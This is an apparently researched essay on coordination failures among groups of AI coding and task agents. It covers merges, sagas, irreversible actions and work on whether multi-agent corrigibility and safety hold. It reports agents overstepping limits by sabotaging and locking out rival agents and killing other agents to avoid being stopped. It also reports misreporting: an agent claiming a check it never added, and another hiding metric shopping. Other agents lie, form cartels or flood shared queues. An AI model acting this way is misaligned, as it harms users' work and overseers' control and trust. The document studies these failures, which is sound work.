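Each file changed on only one branch, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. Both branches worked, but the merged program fails when it tries to import `f_A`.

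A crash like this is easy to notice. Suppose B had instead changed a function to return a delay in milliseconds rather than seconds, and corrected every caller it could find. A's new code would still treat the result as seconds, so a wait of 5 seconds would become 5,000 seconds. The imports would work, and only a test that involves the delay would reveal the mistake.

A worktree gives an agent something close to a database's snapshot isolation, so write skew can occur. Git is more lenient than snapshot isolation in one respect, because it accepts two changes to the same file if they affect different parts of it. It can also be too strict. If two agents indent the same line differently, Git reports a conflict, although the program may behave the same either way.

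### What the agents still share

Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that separate branches don't protect a shared development database, staging environment or cloud account. Suppose two agents, A and B, work in separate worktrees but run their tests against the same database. A renames a column, and B's tests, which passed a minute earlier, begin to fail. B's files contain no record of A's change, so B may reasonably suspect its own latest edit and rewrite code that was correct.

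Hall recommends giving each agent its own database, test data and network ports, and credentials limited to its task. If agents must share a resource, only one should write to it at a time. Generated files also need an owner, because two agents can generate the same client library from different versions of a database schema. Each agent's work can still pass its own tests.

None of this provides a second copy of a live service. In the canary case, the two agents could have drafted their changes in separate worktrees, but they had only one running geo to repair or copy from.

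### How much isolation helps

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents CAID, a system built around worktrees. A manager agent works out how the parts of a project depend on each other and assigns each part only after its dependencies have reached the main branch. Other agents, called engineers, write the parts in their own worktrees, run the relevant tests and commit. The manager merges each commit. If a commit causes a conflict, the engineer who made it has to fetch the latest main branch, resolve the conflict and submit again.

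For comparison, Geng and Neubig ran a version in which all the engineers shared a folder and the manager told them to keep out of each other's files. The table gives the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite.

| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Several agents in one folder | 55.5% | 56.1% |
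| Several agents with a worktree each (CAID) | 63.3% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, several agents in one folder did slightly worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig suggest that this is because the manager had to infer a plan from a research paper, whereas Commit0 comes with a code skeleton that shows how to divide the work. That is plausible, but the differences are small given how much the results vary between runs. On one Commit0 library, CAID passed 34.3 percent of the tests in one run and 8.7 percent in another, in which the manager never assigned an essential file. A difference of that size in one library changes the average over 16 libraries by 1.6 points, about half the gap between the shared folder and the worktrees.

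On Commit0-Lite, CAID took 1,583 seconds, compared with 693 for the single agent, and cost about four times as much. CAID's engineer agents work in parallel, but their changes still have to enter the main branch one at a time. Raising the number of engineers from four to eight lowered the score.

A shared folder can work better than worktrees. In CAID's shared folder, only instructions protected the files. With STORM's version checks and code comments, Claude agents that shared files did far better on the same 16 libraries than agents with separate copies.

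Two agents did much worse than one in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same version of a library. The agents work in separate containers and can message each other, but they can't see each other's code. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

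Messages helped the agents avoid merge conflicts but did not measurably improve their success. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. In one failed task, the agents carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their parameters should take. A low rate of merge conflicts is therefore weak evidence that the agents' changes are compatible.

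CooperBench is a harsher test than most real projects. Its designers chose features that overlap, and no agent gets to see or repair the merged code. CAID's engineers can resolve conflicts, and their later tasks start from the merged version. These differences may explain much of the gap between the two results.

Khatua and colleagues also tested larger teams on 46 tasks. The success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline is expected if every agent's feature has to work. If features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all three would work 57 percent of the time and all four 47 percent. The actual decline was steeper, so the agents probably interfered with each other.

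Anthropic tested much larger groups in August 2026. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. To add code to the game, an agent opened a change request, a proposal to merge its branch.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 change requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and left other files alone. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

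All the games were bad, whichever model built them. They ran too fast or too slowly for a human player and had confusing interfaces, so the merge rate is a poor measure of the product's quality. Agents that keep to separate files can still write incoherent code, such as the broken import in `main.py`.

### Who decides whether a merge is right

Tests are the easiest way to check a merge, provided they run on the merged code. CAID's engineers test their work before submitting it, but another engineer's changes may reach the main branch in the meantime. In the renaming example, each branch would pass its own tests, and only tests run after the merge would expose the broken import. Tests also check only the intentions that somebody has written tests for.

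A reviewing model can read both agents' instructions and look for assumptions that clash. Geng and Neubig tried this during development on eight libraries. When the manager reviewed every round of work, 60.2 percent of tests passed, compared with 55.1 percent when engineers checked their own work, but the runs took 64 percent longer. The reviewer also has to be careful about trusting agents' reports. In one CooperBench run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The other agent could not have found out because it had no access to that branch. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange information a partner can verify, such as the exact signature of a function.

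When agents are left to resolve conflicts between their own edits, they may abandon edits that are still needed. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes how Chroma, a database company, had agents maintain a wiki and resolve their conflicts through Git. Of eight abandoned edits that Escriva examined, one had become unnecessary. In the other seven, the agent gave up after a conflict or an outdated read. "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update," one agent wrote. Eight cases from a company promoting its replacement system can't establish a rate, but this failure is easy to miss because the wiki looks consistent without the missing edit.

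A person may know the project's purpose, which neither agent was told. But 980 change requests in 12 hours is one every 44 seconds, far too many to review carefully. The person who assigned one task may also know nothing about the other. Hall advises whoever resolves a collision to first find out what each agent was trying to protect. Hall warns that asking agents to reconcile each other's changes without that information often produces a third version that nobody intended.

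### Undoing by compensation

Git can reverse a bad merge by adding a commit with the opposite changes. Bookings, payments and most live systems have no such general command, so each action needs its own undo procedure.

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compared correcting a transaction to bookkeeping. An accountant who finds a mistake leaves the original entry in place and adds another to correct it. Likewise, once a transaction has committed, only a further transaction can alter its effects. Gray called this further transaction a compensating transaction. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays them the difference.

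Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, used compensation to break up long transactions that were holding database resources and delaying everyone else. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions, and other users' transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps, C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensations, and step T_j fails, the full sequence is

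T₁, T₂, …, T_(j−1), C_(j−1), …, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) applied this to teams of language-model agents. In their example, a failed flight reservation triggers the cancellation of hotel and train bookings. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Step | Action | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1,000 |
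| T₁ | Book the hotel for 300 | 700 |
| T₂ | Book the train for 80 | 620 |
| T₃ | Try to book the flight, which fails | 620 |
| C₂ | Cancel the train for a refund of 70 | 690 |
| C₁ | Cancel the hotel for a full refund | 990 |

The traveller has no leftover bookings but is 10 poorer. Chang and Geng describe compensation as a return to the original state, which is too strong when cancelling costs money. The hotel may also have turned away another guest while holding the room.

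SagaLLM adds several things that an ordinary saga doesn't need. Language models can lose track of earlier steps in a long conversation, so the system records every action outside the agents' contexts, along with the reasoning behind it and the action that would reverse it. It also records the dependencies between steps so that it can work out what a failure affects. Separate agents with short contexts check important results, because models are unreliable at finding their own errors.

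Compensation can itself fail, for example if the free cancellation period ends while an agent is still deciding what to do. There is also no agreed definition of a correct compensation. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* found many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory.

### When others have already read the result

Chang and Geng say at one point that concurrent workflows end as if they had run one after another, but elsewhere they say that their system relaxes isolation. Compensation alone supports only the second, weaker claim, because other agents can read a step's result before the system reverses it.

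The lecture slides *Transaction Recovery* give a short example, here with a starting value of 200 for x.

| Step | First process | Second process | Stored x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 100 and writes the result | | 300 |
| 2 | | Reads 300, subtracts 100 and gets 200 | 300 |
| 3 | Fails and restores the old value | | 200 |
| 4 | | Writes its result | 200 |

If the first process had never run, the second would have left x at 100. Its actual result still includes the 100 that the rollback was supposed to remove. A database can prevent this by hiding the new value until the first process commits, but a saga can't, because each of its steps commits immediately.

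With agents, a saga's effects can spread beyond the data it changed. Suppose that while the hotel booking exists, another agent reads the traveller's calendar and arranges a client dinner nearby. Cancelling the hotel removes it from the calendar but leaves the dinner in place. The saga has no compensation for the dinner, because a different agent arranged it for a different task.

One remedy is to record who has read each value and pass every correction on to those readers. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork, in which the system kept the chain of dependencies and sent a corrected value to every transaction that had used the wrong one. The expected overhead discouraged most people who looked at it, and Graham Wood later showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. For agents, the record would also have to include values that they keep in their contexts and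 use much later.

In the system that replaced Git at Chroma, an agent's finished edits are kept even when its task has to restart. The agent locks each wiki page when it first reads it. If an older task needs a locked page, the newer task has to release its locks and start again. The agent can then recognise its earlier edits and continue from there, and Escriva reports that a small model did this well enough to build a wiki. The method works because a partial wiki update is usually still useful, and keeping it saves the agent from repeating its reasoning. It wouldn't suit payments, because a partial money transfer isn't useful.

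### Mail, payments and the order of steps

Gray called an action "real" if nothing can undo it, and gave cash dispensers as an example. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, his example was handing someone a dollar bill. The giver can ask for it back, but that is another action, and the other person may refuse. By 2006, Gray had concluded that decades of work on more elaborate transactions had brought little success. According to The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he thought the best option was to run a new transaction that reversed the old one's effects as far as possible.

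Before it starts, an agent needs to put the actions it cannot undo in a safe order. Study notes on Gray's paper, *The Transactions Concept*, give the rule that these "real actions" happen only after the transaction has committed. For a trip, the agent would first make the bookings it can cancel for free, then pay, and send the confirmation email last. If a booking fails, the agent has not yet paid or told anyone. If the email fails, the agent can try sending it again.

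Retrying an action is safe only if the action can't happen twice. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply. The payment may have gone through, so a second request could charge the customer again. The usual solution, given in the notes on Gray's paper, is for the device that performs the action to record that it has done so and ignore repeated commands. A payment service can do this if each request carries a unique number. But an agent that restarts its task may create a new number, and the service would then treat the request as a new payment. The number should come from the task, so that every attempt at the payment uses the same one.

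When a task requires two irreversible payments and either may fail, the agent can't protect the task just by choosing which to make first, because the second may still be refused. It needs at least one of the sellers to offer a hold, which reserves the money or the item and can still be released. The agent can then obtain the hold, make the other payment and confirm the hold, provided the seller has promised to honour it.

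When several agents are working, it is not enough for an agent to finish its own reversible steps before taking an irreversible one. An email saying that a service is repaired may be wrong a minute later because another agent's earlier task was still running. CoAgent and Atomix delay irreversible actions until earlier work can no longer affect them. Without this delay, the agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first email.

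## Incompatible instructions and identical choices

Ordering, merging and undoing can give a good result only if some final state would satisfy every agent's instructions. Suppose one user tells an agent to move a service from Python to Rust, and another user tells a second agent to move the same service to Go. Whichever agent goes last, one user does not get what they asked for, so serializability does not help. Git might merge the two versions without a conflict because they consist of different files, but the service can run only one of them, so somebody has to choose between the goals.

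### Requests that only seem incompatible

Many instructions that seem incompatible can both be satisfied. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that compete for the same lines. In one example, one agent adds an option for selecting fields to a function, another adds an option for compact output, and both put their option in the same argument position. Giving each option its own parameter satisfies both requests. The researchers call these pairs contradictory, but they checked that both requests in every pair can be met together.

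The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 50 of these pairs.

| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents in turn | 54% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two agents in parallel, able to send messages | 20% |
| The same, but each agent also has the other's request | 56% |

Agents recovered most of the loss when they worked in turn or when each knew the other's request. A message channel alone helped little, partly because agents left about a third of the messages unread. When both agents had both requests, they agreed on an owner for the contested code in 85 percent of conversations. The runs where they agreed succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the rest, although agreement may also have been easier on easier tasks.

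Agents that worked in turn sometimes overwrote their predecessor's work, and the rate rose from 15 to 30 percent of hand-offs when Mediratta and colleagues showed agents the edit history. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the earlier edits with their own instructions and replaced them as incorrect attempts at the same task. An agent that knows what another agent did, but not what its user wanted, can easily mistake a legitimate change for an error.

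### Three agents, three languages

In its migration experiment of August 2026, Anthropic told three instances of the same Claude model to port a Python backend, each to a different language, so no result could satisfy all three instructions. Each instance had its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth machine. None of the instances knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model and says that behaviour in real use inspired the test.

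With every model, the agents' suspicion of one another led to increasingly aggressive sabotage. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent shuts the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refuse to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree to a resolution.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders, apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene. More capable models were not always less aggressive, as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes shut the others out before agreeing to a truce.

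Mythos 5's record is hard to explain because Anthropic does not report whether it trained the model to cooperate. Each run also used three copies of the same model, so the runs did not test mixed groups, in which a Mythos 5 agent that stands down might lose to an Opus 4.6 agent that keeps going.

Agents can start such a fight without incompatible instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes agents solving mathematics problems. A faulty setup sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many killed other agents in their folder and tried to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly believed that words in their reasoning were triggering a safety filter that stopped them. Such incidents appear to be rare, since Anthropic found only one in its monitoring of internal use.

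### Do agents that escalate still count as benign?

The migrating agents arguably acted reasonably. Each had a legitimate order and, as far as it could tell, something kept destroying its finished work. Running a service normally includes protecting it from intruders. Anderson describes the agents' goals as only slightly different and suggests that overeagerness can turn small mistakes into conflict, which does not require a hostile aim. The monitoring that found the mathematics incident also reported no "overtly malicious actions".

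The case against calling the agents reasonable rests on what they did. An order to port a program does not authorise an agent to disable someone else's account. An innocent explanation was also available, and at least one agent considered it. A Mythos Preview agent reasoned that removing the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". An agent that recognises this risk and still shuts the others out is not acting reasonably on its own information.

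The case against is stronger, but it applies only from a certain point in the run. An agent that finds its version gone and deploys it again may still be benign, until it takes a step that its instructions and its view don't support. The incompatible orders are for the users to resolve, by deciding on the language. Preventing escalation requires limiting what agents can do. The Mythos Preview agent could consider removing the others' access only because it had full administrative rights.

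Training agents to behave better involves a trade-off. Anderson wants agents to stick to their assigned goals when a group leads them away, but not to use extreme means to achieve them. Agents may join in others' misconduct if they give way too readily, or fight over a backend if they never give way.

### Who decides between the goals

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) points out that many classical methods for resolving such conflicts assume a single coordinator with access to every agent's objectives. Agents that work for different users often have no such coordinator, so a team has to settle in advance whose decision counts.

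One way to handle incompatible instructions is to give each object an owner. If a single team owns the backend, that team chooses the language, and software blocks changes to the backend from agents working for anyone else. The agents must not be able to change these permissions. Ownership works less well when a decision spans several objects. If a second team owns the servers and supports only Go, neither team can choose Rust on its own.

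When several people can change the same object, a team can rank their instructions, for example by putting a lead engineer's above a developer's. CoAgent's ranks set the order of work instead. If the Go agent ranked first and the Rust agent second, the Rust agent would work last and the program would end up in Rust. Agents may also misapply a ranking. In a case from the system card, a human had told a supervising agent and its subagent not to edit a running job, but the subagent then cited an instruction from the supervisor as permission to edit it. A ranking also cannot resolve a conflict between two users with equal authority.

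An agent can then stop and ask. Anthropic wants models to have the judgement to do this when a situation is ambiguous. But if only some agents stop, the most persistent one wins, as in the runs that ended in passivity. Freezing all changes to the contested object until someone answers would be safer. The question also has to reach a person with authority over both tasks, because each agent's own user might repeat the original order. A reasonable trigger would be the first time an agent finds that somebody has reversed its finished work. This would cause some needless interruptions, but short pauses would do less harm than four hours of sabotage.

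In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language. The Rust version won, and the agents working on Go and TypeScript handed over the codebase and stopped following their users' instructions. But the Rust agent had looked for measures that would favour Rust while seeming fair, and had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

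The contest ended the fight and left one working program, which is much better than sabotage. But no user had agreed to choose the language by performance, and a user might have chosen Go because the team already knew how to maintain it. Such a contest fits Anthropic's definition of a truce, so the 98 percent figure measures how often the agents stopped fighting, whether or not someone with authority chose the language.

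### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents with compatible goals can interfere with each other by making the same choice. Copies of one model differ only in their contexts and the software around them, so they often act alike in similar situations. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave a Git branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Adding a unique prefix to each agent's branch names would have prevented that collision.

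A more serious problem arose when Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs through a shared queue on a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

A simple model shows why this is tempting. Suppose the system accepts C jobs an hour and picks them at random from R requests. An agent that sends r of those requests gets, on average,

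C × r/R jobs.

With 20 agents sending equally many requests, each gets C/20. If one agent doubles its rate, its share rises to 2C/21, nearly twice as much. If all of them double, each gets C/20 again and the system has twice as many requests to handle. Processing the requests in a strict order would not reduce their number.

People face the same temptation, but Anthropic expects them to respond in more varied ways. It also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because their contexts will differ. The queue figures come from a single run, so they don't show how severe such overloads usually are.

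*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the same pattern under controlled conditions. Sixteen agents, each with one job, chose between server A, which could process six jobs per round, and server B, which could process two. The agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 12 groups began the same way.

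| Round | Choice | Jobs completed | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 16 agents choose A | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | All 10 remaining agents choose B | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | All 8 remaining agents choose A | 6 | 2 |

The two servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds. Switching to B made sense for any single agent, because B had just been idle, but every other rejected agent had the same information. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again and the jobs finished sooner. The counts therefore made the result worse, even though they were up to date. Identical choices do no harm when the chosen server has room for all the agents, as A would with six jobs left.

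### Breaking the symmetry

A deterministic program always responds in the same way to the same input, so copies that start alike and act at the same moments make the same choice, see the same result and make the same choice again. *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which agents arranged in a ring try to choose different colours from their neighbours, leaves out simple deterministic rules because they provably fail in such symmetric rings. To choose different colours, the agents need either some randomness or some difference between them.

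Ezaki and colleagues tested both in a situation with nine jobs and one round left. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record of a successful request there. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Sending seven agents to A and two to B completes eight jobs, while sending all nine to A completes six. If each agent independently chooses A about 74 percent of the time, they complete 7.40 jobs on average, the most that identical, independent choices can achieve. None of the five models reached that average. Four sent nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs, while Gemini favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88. Telling two of the models that nine agents were still waiting did not help on average.

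The researchers then added a number to each agent's input without explaining what it was for. The table gives the average number of jobs completed.

| Number in the agent's input | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| The same for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 | 6.00 |

The last two rows used the same set of numbers, grouped differently, so the gain for Sol and Gemini came from the differences within each group. Haiku did not use the numbers until the researchers told it to choose B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. The average was below eight because the number of agents given a number under 0.22 varied by chance.

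**Random delays** apply the same idea to a queue. Suppose the system rejects 30 agents at once. If they all retry after ten seconds, they collide again. If each waits a random time of up to a minute, the queue receives one request every two seconds on average. Ordinary software should draw the random number, because copies of a model may pick the same "random" delay. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that instructions to choose at random did not fully solve this problem. Groups whose members shared an identifier still strayed further from the target split than groups whose members each had their own.

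Randomness makes collisions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate the best possible chance that N agents choosing independently from K tasks, with the same probabilities, will all pick different ones:

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For five agents and ten tasks, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30 percent.

**Assigned roles** can rule out collisions if each role comes with its own share of the work. A role name alone is not enough. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two agents had to pick up different balls. With the model's sampling randomness turned off, they never finished, even when one was called Leader and the other Follower. The researchers solved this by having each agent work out a division of labour for the whole team and take the part that belonged to its role. This succeeded in 99.6 percent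 of episodes, compared with 71.1 percent for agents that tried to predict one another's choices. The episodes included targets that several agents had to choose together, where random choices would have led them to different targets. However, fixed shares leave work undone if an agent stops.

**Quotas** limit the damage without making the agents act differently. If a queue accepts at most one request per agent every ten seconds, 20 agents can send it no more than two a second, even if they all make the same choices. The queue has to count all the programs an agent starts as one user, or the agent could get around the quota by starting more.

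## Whether coordination failures among benign agents are a distinct class of risk

Some researchers treat coordination failures as a class of AI risk separate from misuse and from systems that pursue harmful goals. Applied to benign agents, the argument has four premises:

1. The failures occur even when no agent is at fault.
2. Tests of single agents miss them.
3. Making each agent better aligned or more capable does not remove them.
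4. They need remedies of their own.

An aligned agent is one that pursues what the people responsible for it want.

Coordination failures among benign agents could be distinct in their cause, their remedies or their severity. Some have a cause of their own, although fewer than the first premise suggests. The remedies differ from alignment training but mostly come from ordinary software engineering. There is little evidence so far that the harm is unusually severe.

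### Existing classifications

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate | The canary left with a faulty image |
| Conflict | Different | They fail to cooperate | Three agents porting one backend to three languages |
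| Collusion | Often competing | They cooperate where they should not | Pricing agents that jointly keep prices high |

The canary case doesn't fit the first row exactly, because the two agents had different but compatible tasks. The same is true of most agents that share a repository or a cluster, so "compatible goals" describes the class better than "the same goal".

The report argues that work on single agents will not necessarily reduce these risks. For example, users' interests can still clash when each agent is aligned with its own user, and errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound in a network. For miscoordination, the report proposes research on communication, on norms and conventions, and on how agents model one another. All three mainly concern the agents' behaviour, whereas version checks and locks operate in the software that holds the shared data.

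Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that a single organisation controls. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, warns that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. It describes six ways in which such a group can fail:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's errors spread to others.
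- **Communication failures:** agents misread messages, lose information or talk in loops.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's mistakes.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** agents make wrong assumptions about what others know, want or will do.
- **Mixed motives:** each agent sensibly pursues its own objective and the group ends up worse off.

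The agents that flooded a shared queue with requests had mixed motives in this sense. None of the six specifically describes a write based on outdated data. Deficient theory of mind comes closest, but neither agent in the canary case had been told that the other existed.

### When no agent is at fault

Accident researchers made a similar argument long before language models existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow described how small failures in complex, tightly connected systems, such as nuclear plants, can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The engineer Nancy Leveson went further and described accidents caused by interactions among components that all work as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

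A critic could reply that a careful agent would check the state again before acting. If conflicting changes arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average, a five-minute-old reading has a 39 percent chance of being outdated, while a one-second-old reading has only about a 0.2 percent chance. An agent that skips such a quick check before a risky step is arguably at fault, so many stale writes do not satisfy the first premise.

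But a check before the write can't detect a change that comes afterwards. In the canary case, agent B would have had to keep checking long after its task was done. Agent A did see the canary and dismissed it, so it is debatable whether both agents in the best-measured example were blameless. The database replica example is clearer, because each agent can check just before shutting down a replica and still be wrong if the other agent does the same at that moment. But that example is hypothetical, and a last-second check would make the accident rare.

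Another objection is that the fault lies in the specification. This succeeds for the three agents with incompatible porting orders and for the flight booked for the wrong date, where the agent that moved the trip had no instruction to look for existing bookings. It works less well for the canary, because only an instruction that mentioned the other task would have prevented the error, and the person assigning one task may know nothing about the other. If twenty tasks are running, the instructions for each would have to allow for the other nineteen. It is fair to blame the organisation for running them all without a coordination mechanism, but the first premise is only about the agents.

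*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem about dividing responsibility in groups of people and AI agents. The theorem assumes that only those who affected an outcome can be responsible for it, and that what each could have known limits their share. If only two agents are involved and their limits are 30 and 20 percent, half of the responsibility belongs to no one. According to the theorem, such a gap is unavoidable once the group's combined autonomy passes a certain threshold, but below that threshold responsibility can always be fully divided.

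The gap in responsibility exists only if responsibility requires foresight. Companies are often held responsible for outcomes that no single employee could have foreseen, and a company that runs agents can likewise be held responsible for damage even when no agent was at fault.

So when agents with harmless intentions cause a failure, the first premise is true only if a later change invalidated sound work or two agents acted before either could learn of the other's action.

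### What tests of single agents can miss

The second premise relies on the claim that safety properties do not compose. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that many safety properties do not compose. A group may lack a safeguard that each member has, or gain a dangerous capability that no member has.

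*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents can combine their capabilities to reach a forbidden outcome that none of them could reach alone. For example, suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send email but can't read the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither could do so alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that exchange numbers. It gives a pair of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together.

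A less obvious case concerns corrigibility, which means letting people oversee, correct or switch off a system. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies agents that can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch themselves off. Its example is two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

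| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so it waits. The same holds for agent 2, so each is corrigible alone. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to wait, waiting is still better, by 6 to 4. But if it expects agent 2 to act, acting is better, by 3 to 2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Either both wait and get 6 each, or both act without approval and get 3 each.

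The countries are rivals, so this example is closer to conflict than to miscoordination. However, the main theorems cover agents that all receive the same payoff. Agents that are each corrigible are also corrigible together if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but even a slight departure from this condition can make the combined system no longer corrigible.

In one version of the model, an agent waits if the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is confident enough to prefer acting to asking a person who may decide wrongly. Suppose each agent's action has an expected value of 0.4, and carrying out both adds a further 0.15. Either agent would wait if it were alone. If it expects the other to act, its own action is worth

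0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55,

so it acts as well. The agents share a goal and each would defer to a person when alone, but both acting without approval is a stable outcome.

Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has any such outcome, even when a better one exists. Their theorem therefore shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that agents would usually reach it. The agents in the model choose simultaneously and without communicating, and the researchers leave open how larger groups or repeated encounters would change the result.

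Some properties do compose despite these results. If the agents' actions are serializable and each one preserves an invariant, the combined execution preserves it too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two systems that verify separate properties, such as the integrity of an agent's memory and the order of its tool calls, and then combine the results. It still lists verification of multi-agent systems as a gap. Given the theorems, engineers can't assume that agents tested individually are safe as a group, but they can look for conditions under which the group is safe.

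One could also object that a tester can imitate the other agent, for example with a script that changes a file while the agent is thinking, to see whether the agent notices. Such tests would be useful and easy to add, but the tester has to choose a harmful change and when to make it. With 100 kinds of task there are already 4,950 pairs, before allowing for different timings. In the canary case, testing B alone with a scripted repair would show that B followed its instructions correctly. A test would find the fault only if it compared the final state with what both tasks were supposed to achieve.

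The second premise describes current practice fairly well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published since 2023. One of its ten risk categories covers multi-agent risks, including agents that work at cross-purposes. But it finds that the field disproportionately tests risks imposed from outside, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page. It also compares twelve models on four benchmarks and finds no sign that the benchmarks rank the models alike, so even results for single agents may not carry over from one test to another.

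Developers publish their own safety tests in documents called system cards. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in them by August 2026 were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. In Vending Bench Arena, agents run competing businesses, and Claude models have lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. The test therefore mainly covers conflict and collusion, and a model could do well on it and still leave a shared repository incoherent.

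Developers could close this gap in testing by adding to their system cards tests that give agents shared work and check the combined result. CooperBench already measures whether two agents' features work together, and Anthropic has tested agents that share a codebase or a queue.

### Whether better agents would be enough

Newer models coordinate better in some respects, as Anthropic's game-building and migration tests showed. If this trend continues, coordination failures might be a temporary weakness of early agents.

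Part of the problem is missing information. In the test by Mediratta and colleagues, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents did much better when each agent also had the other's request. The model was the same, so greater ability can't explain the improvement. A more capable model might have asked for the other request, but it would still have needed an answer.

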